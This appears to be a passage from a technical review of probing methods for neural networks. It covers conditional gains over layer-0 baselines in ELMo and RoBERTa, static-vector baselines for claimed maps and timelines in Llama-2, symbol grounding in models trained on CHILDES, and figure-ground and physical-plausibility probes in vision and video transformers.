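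Two models can produce the same flat accuracy curve even if only one uses context, as in this invented example. Each model processes 1,000 words, all nouns or verbs. Of these, 800 have only one possible tag, and 200 are ambiguous words like "walk", half of them nouns and half verbs. At layer 0, a probe gets the 800 right and half of the rest by guessing, for 90% accuracy. Model A's later layers pass the embeddings on without using context, so accuracy stays at 90%. Model B's later layers use context to resolve all 200 ambiguous words, but they lose so much information about word identity that the probe misses 100 of the 800 easy ones, which also leaves accuracy at 90%.

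| | Layer 0 | Each later layer | Both together | Gain by subtraction | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0 points | 10 points |

A linear probe can reach 100% on model B because it adds the scores from the embedding and the layer. The embedding contributes a large score for an unambiguous word and none for an ambiguous one, so the layer's score determines the prediction for ambiguous words. Model B's curve is flat because a gain of ten points and a loss of ten points cancel out.

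### What decays in ELMo and RoBERTa

RoBERTa resembles model B but has a much smaller loss. The table gives the coarse-tag results from Hewitt and colleagues' appendix, with gains calculated from the losses. All columns except accuracy are in bits.

| Layer | Accuracy of the layer alone | Loss of the layer alone | Loss with layer 0 added | Gain by subtraction | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
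| 0 | 90.8% | 0.336 | 0.335 | – | – |
| 1 | 96.8% | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 97.6% | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 97.4% | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 96.9% | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Between layers 4 and 12, the gain by subtraction falls by a fifth, while the conditional gain falls by about 3%. Adding layer 0 lowers the loss by 0.008 bits at layer 4 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12. Most of the part-of-speech information that RoBERTa discards near the top was therefore already in the word, which subtraction alone would not show. Accuracy drops by only 0.7 points between these layers, while the loss rises by more than a third.

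In ELMo, the two contextual layers gain 0.20 and 0.16 bits on coarse tags by subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits by conditioning. Hewitt and Liang suspected, from their control tasks, that the first layer does better at tagging partly because word identity is easier to read there. The conditioning results support this, because the first layer's lead falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, a drop of about half given that the figures are rounded to two decimals. For dependency labels (the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on), the lead shrinks proportionally less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

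Conditioning barely changes the shape of the curves for named entities and sentiment. RoBERTa's sentiment gain peaks at layer 7, at 0.181 bits by subtraction and 0.188 by conditioning, and falls to 0.060 and 0.076 by layer 12. A linear probe therefore recovers less of the contextual information about sentiment in the last layers, and fading word information explains little of the drop. Sentiment accuracy rises only from 80.8% at layer 0 to 81.3% at layer 2, then climbs to 87.7% at layer 7.

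Differences of a few thousandths of a bit on the sentiment task are noise. Giving the probe layer 0 as well as layer 4 raised its loss from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, which could not happen with the best possible probes. The part-of-speech result is more reliable because the gap between the two measures grows steadily from layer 4 to layer 12.

### Gains from one layer to the next

A conditional gain of 0.22 bits at layer 12 doesn't say which block produced it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore replaced the fixed baseline with the layer just below. Their local conditional gain at layer $i$ is

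$$\mathrm{LCP}_i = \mathrm{Acc}([l_i;\, l_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1}),$$

and a layer's share of what they call emergent information is

$$\mathrm{EMI}_i = \frac{\max(0,\mathrm{LCP}_i)}{\sum_{k}\max(0,\mathrm{LCP}_k)}.$$

The simpler version, $\mathrm{Acc}(l_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(l_{i-1})$, is just the slope of the ordinary layer profile. In practice the two gave similar pictures.

Kunz and Kuhlmann used seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, and probes with one hidden layer of 64 units. They scored part-of-speech tagging separately for words carrying their usual tag and words carrying a less usual one. If "walk" is mostly a verb in the data, its uses as a noun fall into the second group. They also had probes locate a word's syntactic parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent. These are the average shares across the seven models:

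| Task | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tags | 23.5% | 54.0% | 75.7% |
| Less usual tags | 35.4% | 61.8% | 76.5% |
| Syntactic parent | 19.8% | 47.3% | 67.1% |
| Syntactic grandparent | 15.7% | 40.3% | 61.5% |

The first three layers supply about 76% of the emergent information for both the usual and the less usual tags. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected the less usual tags to emerge later because they need context, but layer 1 contributes a larger share for them than for the usual tags. Accuracy on the less usual tags peaks at layer 6.1 on average, while the largest local gain comes at layer 1.3. Where a model represents part of speech therefore depends on whether one means the layer where it is easiest to read or the layers that add most of the information about it.

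The models vary widely around these averages. For usual tags, the first three layers' share runs from 47% in the German model to 97% in the Hebrew one. Less usual tags emerge earlier than usual ones in Swedish (89% against 58% by layer 3) and later in Turkish (52% against 80%). Grandparents generally emerge later than parents, but in Hebrew the order is reversed. The models differ in training data as well as language, so these results can't show which of the two is responsible. An ordering of tasks found in one model shouldn't be generalized to all transformers.

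The shares can also mislead when the curve is flat, because they add up to 100% however small the total gain is. In model A every local gain is zero, so the shares are undefined. With a little noise, some layers would show tiny positive gains, and the formula would divide the full 100% among them. This affects usual tags most, since their accuracy starts high and leaves little to gain. The formula also ignores losses, as Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge, so information that disappears at layer 5 and returns at layer 6 counts twice. Papers that report these shares should also report the total gain.

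Kunz and Kuhlmann also conclude that the features that matter most for these tasks must be fairly shallow, because the biggest jump comes as soon as the model can use any context at all.

### Cues that come from other words

One attention layer can copy "a" to the position of "walk". A probe there could follow the rule that a word after "a" is a noun, which gets many ambiguous words right with hardly any grammar. Conditional probing counts this as new information, because the embedding of "walk" contains nothing about its neighbours. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites Kunz and Kuhlmann for the claim that high probe scores often come from superficial context cues like this.

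For part of speech this may be acceptable, since the neighbouring words are legitimate evidence. It is a serious blind spot for properties of a whole prompt. For the angry customer messages, conditioning on the final colon's own embedding changes nothing, because that embedding never varies:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y),$$

and a copied "refund" counts in full as new information.

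A baseline that contains the suspected cue fixes this. If $B$ is the average of all the token embeddings, it covers any cue that a linear probe can read from word counts. Hewitt and colleagues' sentiment experiment in effect used this baseline, because it averaged the sentence's word vectors at every layer, including layer 0. Its conditional gain is therefore better evidence of composed meaning than the part-of-speech gain. Leung's negation label would also keep its gain under this baseline, because a linear probe on the averaged embeddings scored no better than chance.

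Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the choice of baseline explicit. The researcher declares a restricted set of input information $O$, chosen to fit the question, and measures how well it predicts the target. This is the floor. The ceiling is how well the full input $I$ can predict the target. With $R^2$ as the share of variance explained, the conditional gain becomes a fraction of the distance between them:

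$$U_{H|O} = \frac{R^2_{O,H} - \rho^2_O}{\rho^2_I - \rho^2_O}$$

Here $R^2_{O,H}$ is the score of a probe given both $O$ and the representation $H$, $\rho^2_O$ is the floor, and $\rho^2_I$ is the ceiling.

The ceiling matters when someone compares gains across datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect varies between them. On test data where sampling error dominated, the conditional gain for the main target fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The distance from floor to ceiling also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the fraction recovered stayed at 0.95, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation got much worse.

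Garg could also calculate the ceiling exactly in that task, because the process that generated the data was known. With natural text, researchers have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is. The floor is easier to apply to language models. When no single baseline is obviously right, Garg suggests a series of baselines, each containing the one before. For a prompt-level label, the first could use the embedding at the reading position, the second could add the average embedding, and the third could add pairs of adjacent words. If the gain disappears when the average embedding is added, word counts were enough to explain it. Static word vectors serve as a similar baseline for testing claims that language models contain maps or timelines.

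### Word identity and inflection in current models

Models newer than ELMo and RoBERTa show a similar split between word identity and grammar. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models of up to 8 billion parameters that together cover six languages. One set of probes predicted a word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and the other predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, the linear probes' accuracy on lexemes began at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, while their accuracy on inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer. Lexeme accuracy fell most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

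Li and Subramani conclude that transformers maintain inflection across layers while giving up some word identity. The flat inflection curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because inflection is often visible in the spelling, and when the tokenizer splits a word, their probes read its last piece. If "jumped" becomes "jump" and "ed", the probe reads "ed". Inflection did have a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, but selectivity doesn't detect a cue like this. Ambiguous forms would be more useful to test, such as "walked", which is a past tense in "she walked" and a participle in "she had walked". Li and Subramani mention in an early version of the paper that they don't examine such forms separately. Conditional probing on these forms would show whether the flat curve reflects anything beyond the spelling.

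Li and Subramani acknowledge that the lexeme task is harder to begin with, because there are far more lexemes than inflections and many are rare. That could account for part of the gap between the two curves, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on the same lexemes drops with depth.

Their comparison of attention outputs with the residual stream gives more direct evidence of how word information persists. In the middle layers, probes for lexemes scored roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. Most of the word identity there was probably already in the stream, and attention wasn't writing it again. Probe accuracy can also stay high when the way a layer encodes a property changes. Some models compress their middle layers into very few dimensions, and pushing activations from one inflection towards another worked less well at those layers, even though the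 probes stayed accurate.

Word identity doesn't always decline steadily. Rizwan and colleagues found a dip about 40% to 60% of the way through the network, where exact tokens were hardest to read. Performance on most of their semantic tasks also stalled or got worse there, and their paraphrase test had the most errors in this region even though word identity was weakest.

This also makes subtraction riskier in current models than it was in RoBERTa. If word identity becomes harder to decode in the middle layers and then easier again, the gain calculated by subtraction can fall and rise with it even when the contextual information stays the same. Giving the probe the input embedding alongside each layer's representation should remove most of that effect.

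Another option is the Word-in-Context task, in which the same word occurs in two sentences and the label is whether it has the same meaning in both. The word's input embedding is identical in both sentences, so the signal has to come from context. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2024) used this task on the 32 layers of Llama-2 and found the best results around layers 6 to 8. Neighbouring words could still supply much of the signal, since "bank" next to "river" hardly needs deep processing.

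## Places, dates and the grounding of words

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that probing accuracy rises across layers. The latitude of Paris is the same in every sentence that mentions the city, so a model could also store it with the word, making it available at layer 0. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn linear representations of where places are and when things happened, and saw this as evidence that the models learn more than surface statistics.

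### The maps in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names, each with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 entries: places in the world, in the United States and in New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each name through a model, took the residual stream at the name's last token, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. They scored each probe by its $R^2$ on names it hadn't seen.

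In every dataset, $R^2$ rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, with $R^2$ rising between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 from 0.881 to 0.911 for world places, from 0.219 to 0.359 for New York, and from 0.564 to 0.746 for headlines. Pythia, an older family of models, scored far lower. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

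Their checks were mostly about the probe. Nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones. Asking the model for the location made little difference, while ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the score considerably. They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose the model has a separate direction for membership of each country $c$. A linear probe can then give each direction the latitude of that country's centre,

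$$\widehat{\text{latitude}} = \sum_c \text{latitude}_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{place is in } c],$$

and draw a passable world map from a model that only knows which country each place is in.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was held out. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since features for larger or smaller regions could produce the same result.

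Gurnee and Tegmark didn't run a static baseline. They point out that earlier studies that recovered coordinates from word embeddings covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

### The same names with static word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran that baseline on two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures. Barenholtz used GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector learned from the words near it in text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained linear probes on the averages, using the same training and test split. Barenholtz also reran Llama-2-7B and got close to the published scores.

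| Input to the probe | Latitude, $R^2$ | Longitude, $R^2$ | Year of death, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

GloVe and Word2Vec, with no network, reach between 53% and 65% of Llama's score at layer 24. Llama's own layer 0 does about as well as they do if the probe reads the whole name. At the last token of "Fenway Park", layer 0 contains only the embedding of the last piece of the name. Reading only that token lowers $R^2$ only slightly for places, but for historical figures it lowers it from 0.52 to 0.31. The gain over layer 0 for year of death is therefore 0.47 if the layer-0 probe reads only the last token, and 0.26 if it reads the whole name.

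Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors lie closest to the names of eastern and western places. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Closeness to some single words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of those words refers to a coordinate.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such vectors contain maps and timelines. Word embedding models approximately learn the main eigenvectors of a table $M$ of how much more often than chance two words occur near each other:

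$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

For the months of the year, $M_{ij}$ depends almost entirely on how far apart the two months are. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of a table like that are sine and cosine waves. If $x$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ over the year, the vector for a month is proportional to

$$\left[a_1 \cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\right].$$

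Historical years don't wrap around, but their vectors also consist of waves, with slightly different frequencies. A linear probe can add these waves to approximate the date, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. Similar reasoning applies to places, with distance on the map instead of distance in time.

When the association between words decays exponentially with distance, at a scale $\sigma$, the amplitudes are

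$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

for a large number of words. They shrink as $n$ grows, so most of the variation between vectors is in the slow waves, which encode rough position. One would therefore expect static vectors to be better at the region or era than at the exact place or year.

The geometry remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season and so link the months indirectly. Their proofs cover only word embeddings, but they found closely matching shapes inside large language models.

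Training can put this kind of signal directly into the embedding table, so it does not depend on later layers. An accurate probe on place names is therefore poor evidence that the network has computed a map.

### What the network adds

Static vectors still score well below Llama's layer 24. When Barenholtz gave the probe GloVe vectors together with layer 24, the scores stayed at 0.88 for latitude, 0.88 for longitude and 0.78 for year of death, so GloVe adds almost nothing to Llama. By the logic of conditional probing, Llama adds 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28 respectively to what GloVe provides.

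Most of the gain comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting each place's position as the average position of places in its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe.

However, Llama's activations contain more local geography than this 0.35 suggests. Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that a linear map could predict from the country label, which brought $R^2$ down to about zero. A new probe trained on the remainder ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had probably relied mostly on differences between countries, since they account for most of the variance. After Barenholtz also removed whatever GloVe could predict beyond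 the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. The remaining information might still be group membership on a smaller scale, such as which state an American town is in, but a linear map from GloVe doesn't supply it.

Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each person or place with a Wikipedia article. Unlike an average of word vectors, these vectors distinguish between the people and places called "Washington". On the names they cover, they score 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. They match Pythia-2.8B's $R^2$ on coordinates but are less precise, with a median error of 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama.

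This suggests an explanation for the rise through the first half of the network. Llama has to identify the place or person from the tokens in the name, and may then retrieve what it has learned about them. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the components that build the maps to be similar or identical to those that recall facts, which earlier work had located in the early and middle feed-forward layers. If so, the network performs computation that a probe can't reproduce at layer 0, but it may be retrieving a richer set of word associations rather than a map.

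A true map should also help with regions missing from the probe's training data. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, every representation did worse than guessing the average position, with $R^2$ for Llama at $-0.22$ for latitude and $-0.64$ for longitude. This is a hard test because, if the coordinates are sums of waves, a probe fitted to one part of the world may be wrong elsewhere even if the model's geometry is sound. Llama and Pythia did better when Barenholtz held out blocks of death years, with $R^2$ of 0.19 and 0.11, while GloVe scored $-0.11$.

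Static baselines also can't explain the results of experiments that change the network. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlates with release dates at 0.77. By fixing it at different values, they could change the publication date the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The model evidently uses something related to dates, although an association with the vocabulary of a decade might have the same effect.

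There is no known published reply from Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding and success on new names don't show that language models have a world model, but doesn't claim that they lack one. The current version of Barenholtz's paper dates from 6 October 2026, and the largest model in it is Llama-2-7B. Nobody appears to have compared static vectors with the 70-billion-parameter model on the same names in this much detail.

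### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz applied the same static-vector baseline to two claims about feelings. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from matched control sentences. On one of their two sentence sets, the models' AUROC was 0.91 to 1.00, static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, and an independent review's keyword baseline reached 0.73. The static vectors did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the directions in all 25 models could make.

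The other claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories that never name the emotion. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used a replication set with twelve emotions. Static vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A writer who can't use "desperate" will still mention an arrest or a lost job, and words like these are close to "desperate" in embedding space. Leung's vocabulary-disjoint split failed for the same reason. There is no score for Claude on the replication stories, so we can't tell how much of the original result static vectors reproduce. Static vectors also can't explain the steering experiments in either study, where adding a direction to the model's activations changed its output.

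### Linking a spoken word to a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a link that a model can't store with the word. They asked whether a model uses a description of the scene to predict what a speaker will say next. They trained small models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, with notes on what people are doing. Each word had two separate tokens, an environmental one for scene descriptions and a linguistic one for speech. The two tokens for "horse" started out as unrelated as those for any two different words, so the model had to learn the connection from the data.

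In one test, the scene reads "asked for a new book", the child then says "I love this", and the model predicts the next spoken word. In the mismatched version, the scene mentions a toy instead. Wu and colleagues compared the surprisal of the spoken word "book" in the two versions. Surprisal is $s = -\log P$, so it is low when the model expects the word. For a word $v$, with environmental token $v_E$ and linguistic token $v_L$, the grounding information gain is

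$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\left[\,s(v_L \mid c, u_E) - s(v_L \mid c, v_E)\,\right],$$

where $c$ is the rest of the prompt and $u$ is some other noun. Wu and colleagues averaged over ten prompts and 99 alternative nouns for each of 100 words. A model that ignored the noun in the scene would score exactly zero, however common the word "book" was in its training data.

In the Transformers, the spoken word's surprisal fell steadily during training when the scene matched the word, but soon levelled off when it didn't. To find where the models link the two, Wu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its effect on the loss. By this measure, the flow from the scene word to the position just before the spoken word was strongest in layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer model. They call a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its total flow goes from the scene word to that position.

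They then set the output of these heads to zero. After 20,000 training steps, each prompt had an average of 6.7 aggregate heads, and removing them raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. Removing the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 4.76. If the logarithms are natural, removing the aggregate heads cut the typical probability of the right word by more than half. Removing the same heads when the scene is mismatched would be a useful further check. If these heads carry the identity of the object, surprisal should then stay the same or fall, because the heads would be bringing in the wrong word.

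Removing the "gather" heads, which collect information at the scene word from earlier tokens, did no more harm than removing random heads. The gather heads were mostly in layers 3 and 4. In *Test-Time Training Done Better*, a set of research notes on the project, Ma (2025) explains that each spoken word has only one matching scene word, so the model can fetch it in a single step.

Wu and colleagues also used a tuned lens, a trained linear map from a layer's activations to the model's output, to get a next-word prediction from each layer. Midway through training, predictions began to improve markedly from layer 7. This is weaker evidence about location than the head removals, because early layers tend to be poor at predicting any next word. A probe trained to name the object in the scene might succeed at an earlier layer.

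### Is this more than co-occurrence?

Wu and colleagues checked whether the gain only reflects how often the two forms of a word occur together in training. The number of 512-token chunks containing both forms predicted the gain well early in training but less well later, even as the gain kept growing. They conclude that the models come to rely on something richer than co-occurrence. The weaker prediction could also be a ceiling effect, since frequency would matter less once the model had learned the rarer pairs too.

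In a more direct test described by Ma, the team removed all the training data that contained matching pairs, about a third of the total, and a noticeable gap between matched and mismatched scenes remained. Memorised pairs therefore can't fully explain the gap, but co-occurrence more broadly still might. "Horse" in a scene and "horse" in speech can each appear near words about riding or farms, and those indirect links survive the removal. Karkada and colleagues saw the same thing with months.

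The gain also depended on the type of network. Mamba-2, which reads text in order and updates a fixed-size memory depending on the input, showed a clear gain. A four-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, showed very little, although its small gain increasingly tracked how often the pairs occurred together. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result to how an LSTM compresses everything into its running state and can't look up an earlier item by content. The LSTM also lacked residual connections, but that can't be the whole reason, because a four-layer Mamba-2 without them still showed the gain. Ma acknowledges that the LSTM may have less capacity, so the result doesn't show that LSTMs can't learn such links.

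Middle-layer attention may not be essential either, since Ma reports that the gain persisted when the team replaced layers 4 to 7 of the Transformer with Mamba-2 layers.

The effect also appeared, somewhat more weakly, when Wu and colleagues replaced the scene descriptions with photographs. Aggregate heads were again important. What a probe can read about an image in the first layers is a separate question and depends on the image encoder.

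### Two meanings of grounding

Gurnee and Tegmark consider a representation grounded if it reflects the real world, for instance if a probe can recover the coordinates of Paris from the vector for "Paris". Ma defines grounding as mapping a source to an external resource, which in the CHILDES experiments is the scene description in the prompt. If $w$ is the word and $c$ its context, the label is $y = f(w)$ in the first case and $y = f(w, c)$ in the second.

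If a label depends only on the word, a probe can in principle read it at layer 0, and for places a layer-0 probe explains about half the variance. Later layers can still make the label easier to read, especially when a name has several tokens or refers to more than one place.

At layer 0, a probe can't read a scene-dependent label from the position where the model predicts the next word, because the token there is "this" whether the scene contains a book or a toy. A probe that averages over the whole prompt would detect the book at layer 0, so its accuracy could be perfectly flat across layers without showing that the model had connected the scene to the speech.

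The learned pairing between the two forms of "horse" may itself be stored in the embeddings, as place associations are. The model would then need context only to find out which object is in the current scene. Attention can provide this by moving the scene word to the position where the model needs it. Moving the word is a large part of what Wu and colleagues mean by grounding, whereas moving "refund" to the final colon in the angry customer messages was a shortcut, since the property of interest there was anger.

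Neither line of work fully meets the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's classic definition of grounding, in which symbols get their meaning from sensory and bodily experience. In the place experiments, the researcher supplies the coordinates when training the probe. In the CHILDES experiments, the "environment" is more text, and Wu and colleagues accept that one could describe the result as binding symbols to each other. The experiments with photographs come closer to meeting Harnad's definition.

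Barenholtz proposes testing names whose described location conflicts with their usual associations, which would combine the two kinds of label. For example, a prompt might describe a novel in which Marseille is a port in northern Norway. A latitude probe at layer 0 would still predict a latitude in southern France, so any northward shift in later layers would have to come from the context. If the prediction didn't move, the result would be ambiguous, because the mistake might come from the probe rather than the model, as with Choo and colleagues' deceptive requests.

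## Images and video: signals readable from the first layers

In images, texture and position can be shortcuts, as "refund" is in text. Grass is usually background, and photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a probe can often tell an object from its surroundings without using the object's shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) kept the probes fixed and changed the test images to test how far such cues explain a fairly flat accuracy curve.

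### Separating an object from its background

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. The paper covers 25 of these models, whose training tasks range from naming objects to filling in hidden patches. At every layer, a linear probe classifies each patch as figure (the object) or ground (everything else). The training images are photographs with one dominant object, and patches that straddle its outline are excluded.

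On held-out photographs, the best layer of each model scores between 95.8% and 98.2%. A baseline that uses only a patch's position in the frame scores 79.8%. Accuracy rises over the first few layers and peaks around the middle, but the paper describes the curves as relatively flat, and early layers already do reasonably well.

The same probes then classified artificial images without retraining. One set keeps the outlines from the test photographs and fills figure and ground with random textures or colours. The other sets use simple shapes to isolate single cues: a shape surrounded by background, a convex region next to a concave one, stripes of constant width, and columns with mirror-symmetric edges. The table gives accuracy for three models, each at the layer that did best on validation photographs. The area rule is a baseline that receives the true regions and picks the figure by size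 alone.

| Test images | BEiT-3-L | DeiT-3-L | FlexiViT-B | Position only | Area rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.1% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| Random textures | 98.6% | 94.6% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 94.4% |
| Surrounded shape | 98.6% | 94.0% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 66.0% |
| Convex region | 73.0% | 61.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Parallel stripes | 63.5% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
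| Symmetric columns | 50.1% | 51.1% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

The random-texture set includes versions with the figure and ground textures swapped. A probe that takes one texture for an object and the other for background would get every patch right in one version and every patch wrong in the other, averaging 50%. Leung's negated sentences make single-word cues uninformative in the same way.

On photographs, early-layer and middle-layer probes differ little in accuracy, but on the artificial images the early-layer probes fell to around chance. (The paper shows these per-layer scores only as graphs.) The early layers' accuracy on photographs therefore came largely from cues that only correlate with being an object, while probes in the middle layers of many models relied on something closer to shape. This is the clearest case I know of in which changing the test set separates the two readings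 of a flat curve.

However, as with Choo and colleagues' deceptive requests, the drop may come from the probe rather than from the early layers. BEiT-3-L scores 73.0% on convex regions with the photograph-trained probe, but 97.7% with a probe trained on such images. Training probes on the random-texture images at each layer would help show which is responsible.

The random textures are also a weaker test of shape than they look, because the area rule scores 94.4% on them, nearly the same as DeiT-3-L's 94.6%. Surrounded shapes are a better test, because the area rule drops to 66.0% on them while DeiT-3-L stays at 94.0%.

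A flat curve also makes it risky to choose a layer by its accuracy on familiar data. For convexity and parallelism, some later layers did better than the ones chosen on photographs. When many layers score within a point of each other, small differences determine which ranks first, and that layer may not generalise best.

### Physical plausibility in a video model

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) probed VideoMAE-base, a 12-block video transformer, for whether clips from the IntPhys benchmark are physically possible. In the impossible clips, objects vanish, teleport or pass through each other. Alam calls a flat stretch of the probing accuracy curve a "physics emergence zone".

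The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, apparently on the 288 clips in Alam's training and validation sets. Each score matches a whole number of correct clips out of 288 to within 0.01 points, so the last column gives those counts.

| Alam's layer | Accuracy | Correct out of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.80% (±3.5) | 201 |
| 1 | 69.44% (±4.5) | 200 |
| 2 | 69.10% (±5.3) | 199 |
| 3 | 67.37% (±2.7) | 194 |
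| 5 | 70.14% (±1.3) | 202 |
| 7 | 62.14% (±2.7) | 179 |
| 11 | 65.96% (±2.5) | 190 |

Accuracy peaks at layer 5, where the probe classifies one more clip correctly than at layer 0. Alam's layer 0 is the output of the first block, not the embeddings. Without a score for the embeddings, the results show no low starting point from which accuracy could have emerged.

Alam defines the zone as

$$\left\{\, l : a_l \ge \max_{l'} a_{l'} - 0.05 \,\right\},$$

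where $a_l$ is the accuracy at layer $l$. The cutoff is thus 65.14%, which layers 2, 3 and 11 also pass, although Alam includes only layers 0, 1 and 5. A more basic problem is that every curve has layers near its own maximum. On a perfectly flat curve, the definition would make the whole network an emergence zone.

The term comes from *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which did report a rise. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting representations of hidden parts of a clip, linear probes on IntPhys were near chance in the early layers, then jumped to roughly 85–95% accuracy about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but its smaller versions showed no reliable emergence. Alam used the base version of the original VideoMAE, which Joseph and colleagues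 didn't test. Alam calls the smooth plateau from the first block onwards consistent with their result, but it doesn't replicate the rise they found.

Joseph and colleagues also had better controls. Object counting, image classification and ordinary video classification showed no jump at one third of the depth, while detecting shuffled frames did, which ties the jump to tasks that depend on temporal order. When they blocked attention between nearby moments in the layers around the transition, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while image classification fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. Speed was readable from the early layers, but the direction of motion became readable only at the transition.

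A hypothetical set of matched clips shows why a probe should struggle in early layers. A ball is present both before and after a screen passes, absent both times, present only before, or present only after. The last two cases are physically impossible, so the label is "present before" XOR "present after". A linear probe that adds up evidence from separate frames can't classify all four correctly, by the same proof as for negation.

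Matched clips can also distort the score if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data. Joseph and colleagues used grouped folds, which keep related clips together. Alam balanced the folds by label but doesn't mention grouping. Without grouping, a probe that mainly recognises scenes may give a test clip the label of its match in the training data. If the match has the opposite label, the prediction is wrong, and accuracy can fall below 50%. Alam notes that the probe can learn the reversed direction when data are scarce. When validation accuracy is below 50%, Alam flips the probe and reports one minus the accuracy. A probe that was 30% accurate because it recognised scenes would then appear to be 70% accurate on physics. Alam doesn't report which scores were flipped, so this is only a possible explanation of the plateau, but using grouped folds without the flip would test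 it.

Alam's steering experiments don't rescue the claim. Alam added the probe's own weight vector, scaled by a factor $\alpha$, to every token, and measured whether the layer-5 probe changed its classification. Write $w$ for the probe's weights, $b$ for its intercept and $f$ for the average activation. Steering at layer 5 changes the probe's score to

$$w^\top\!\left(f + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = w^\top f + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert.$$

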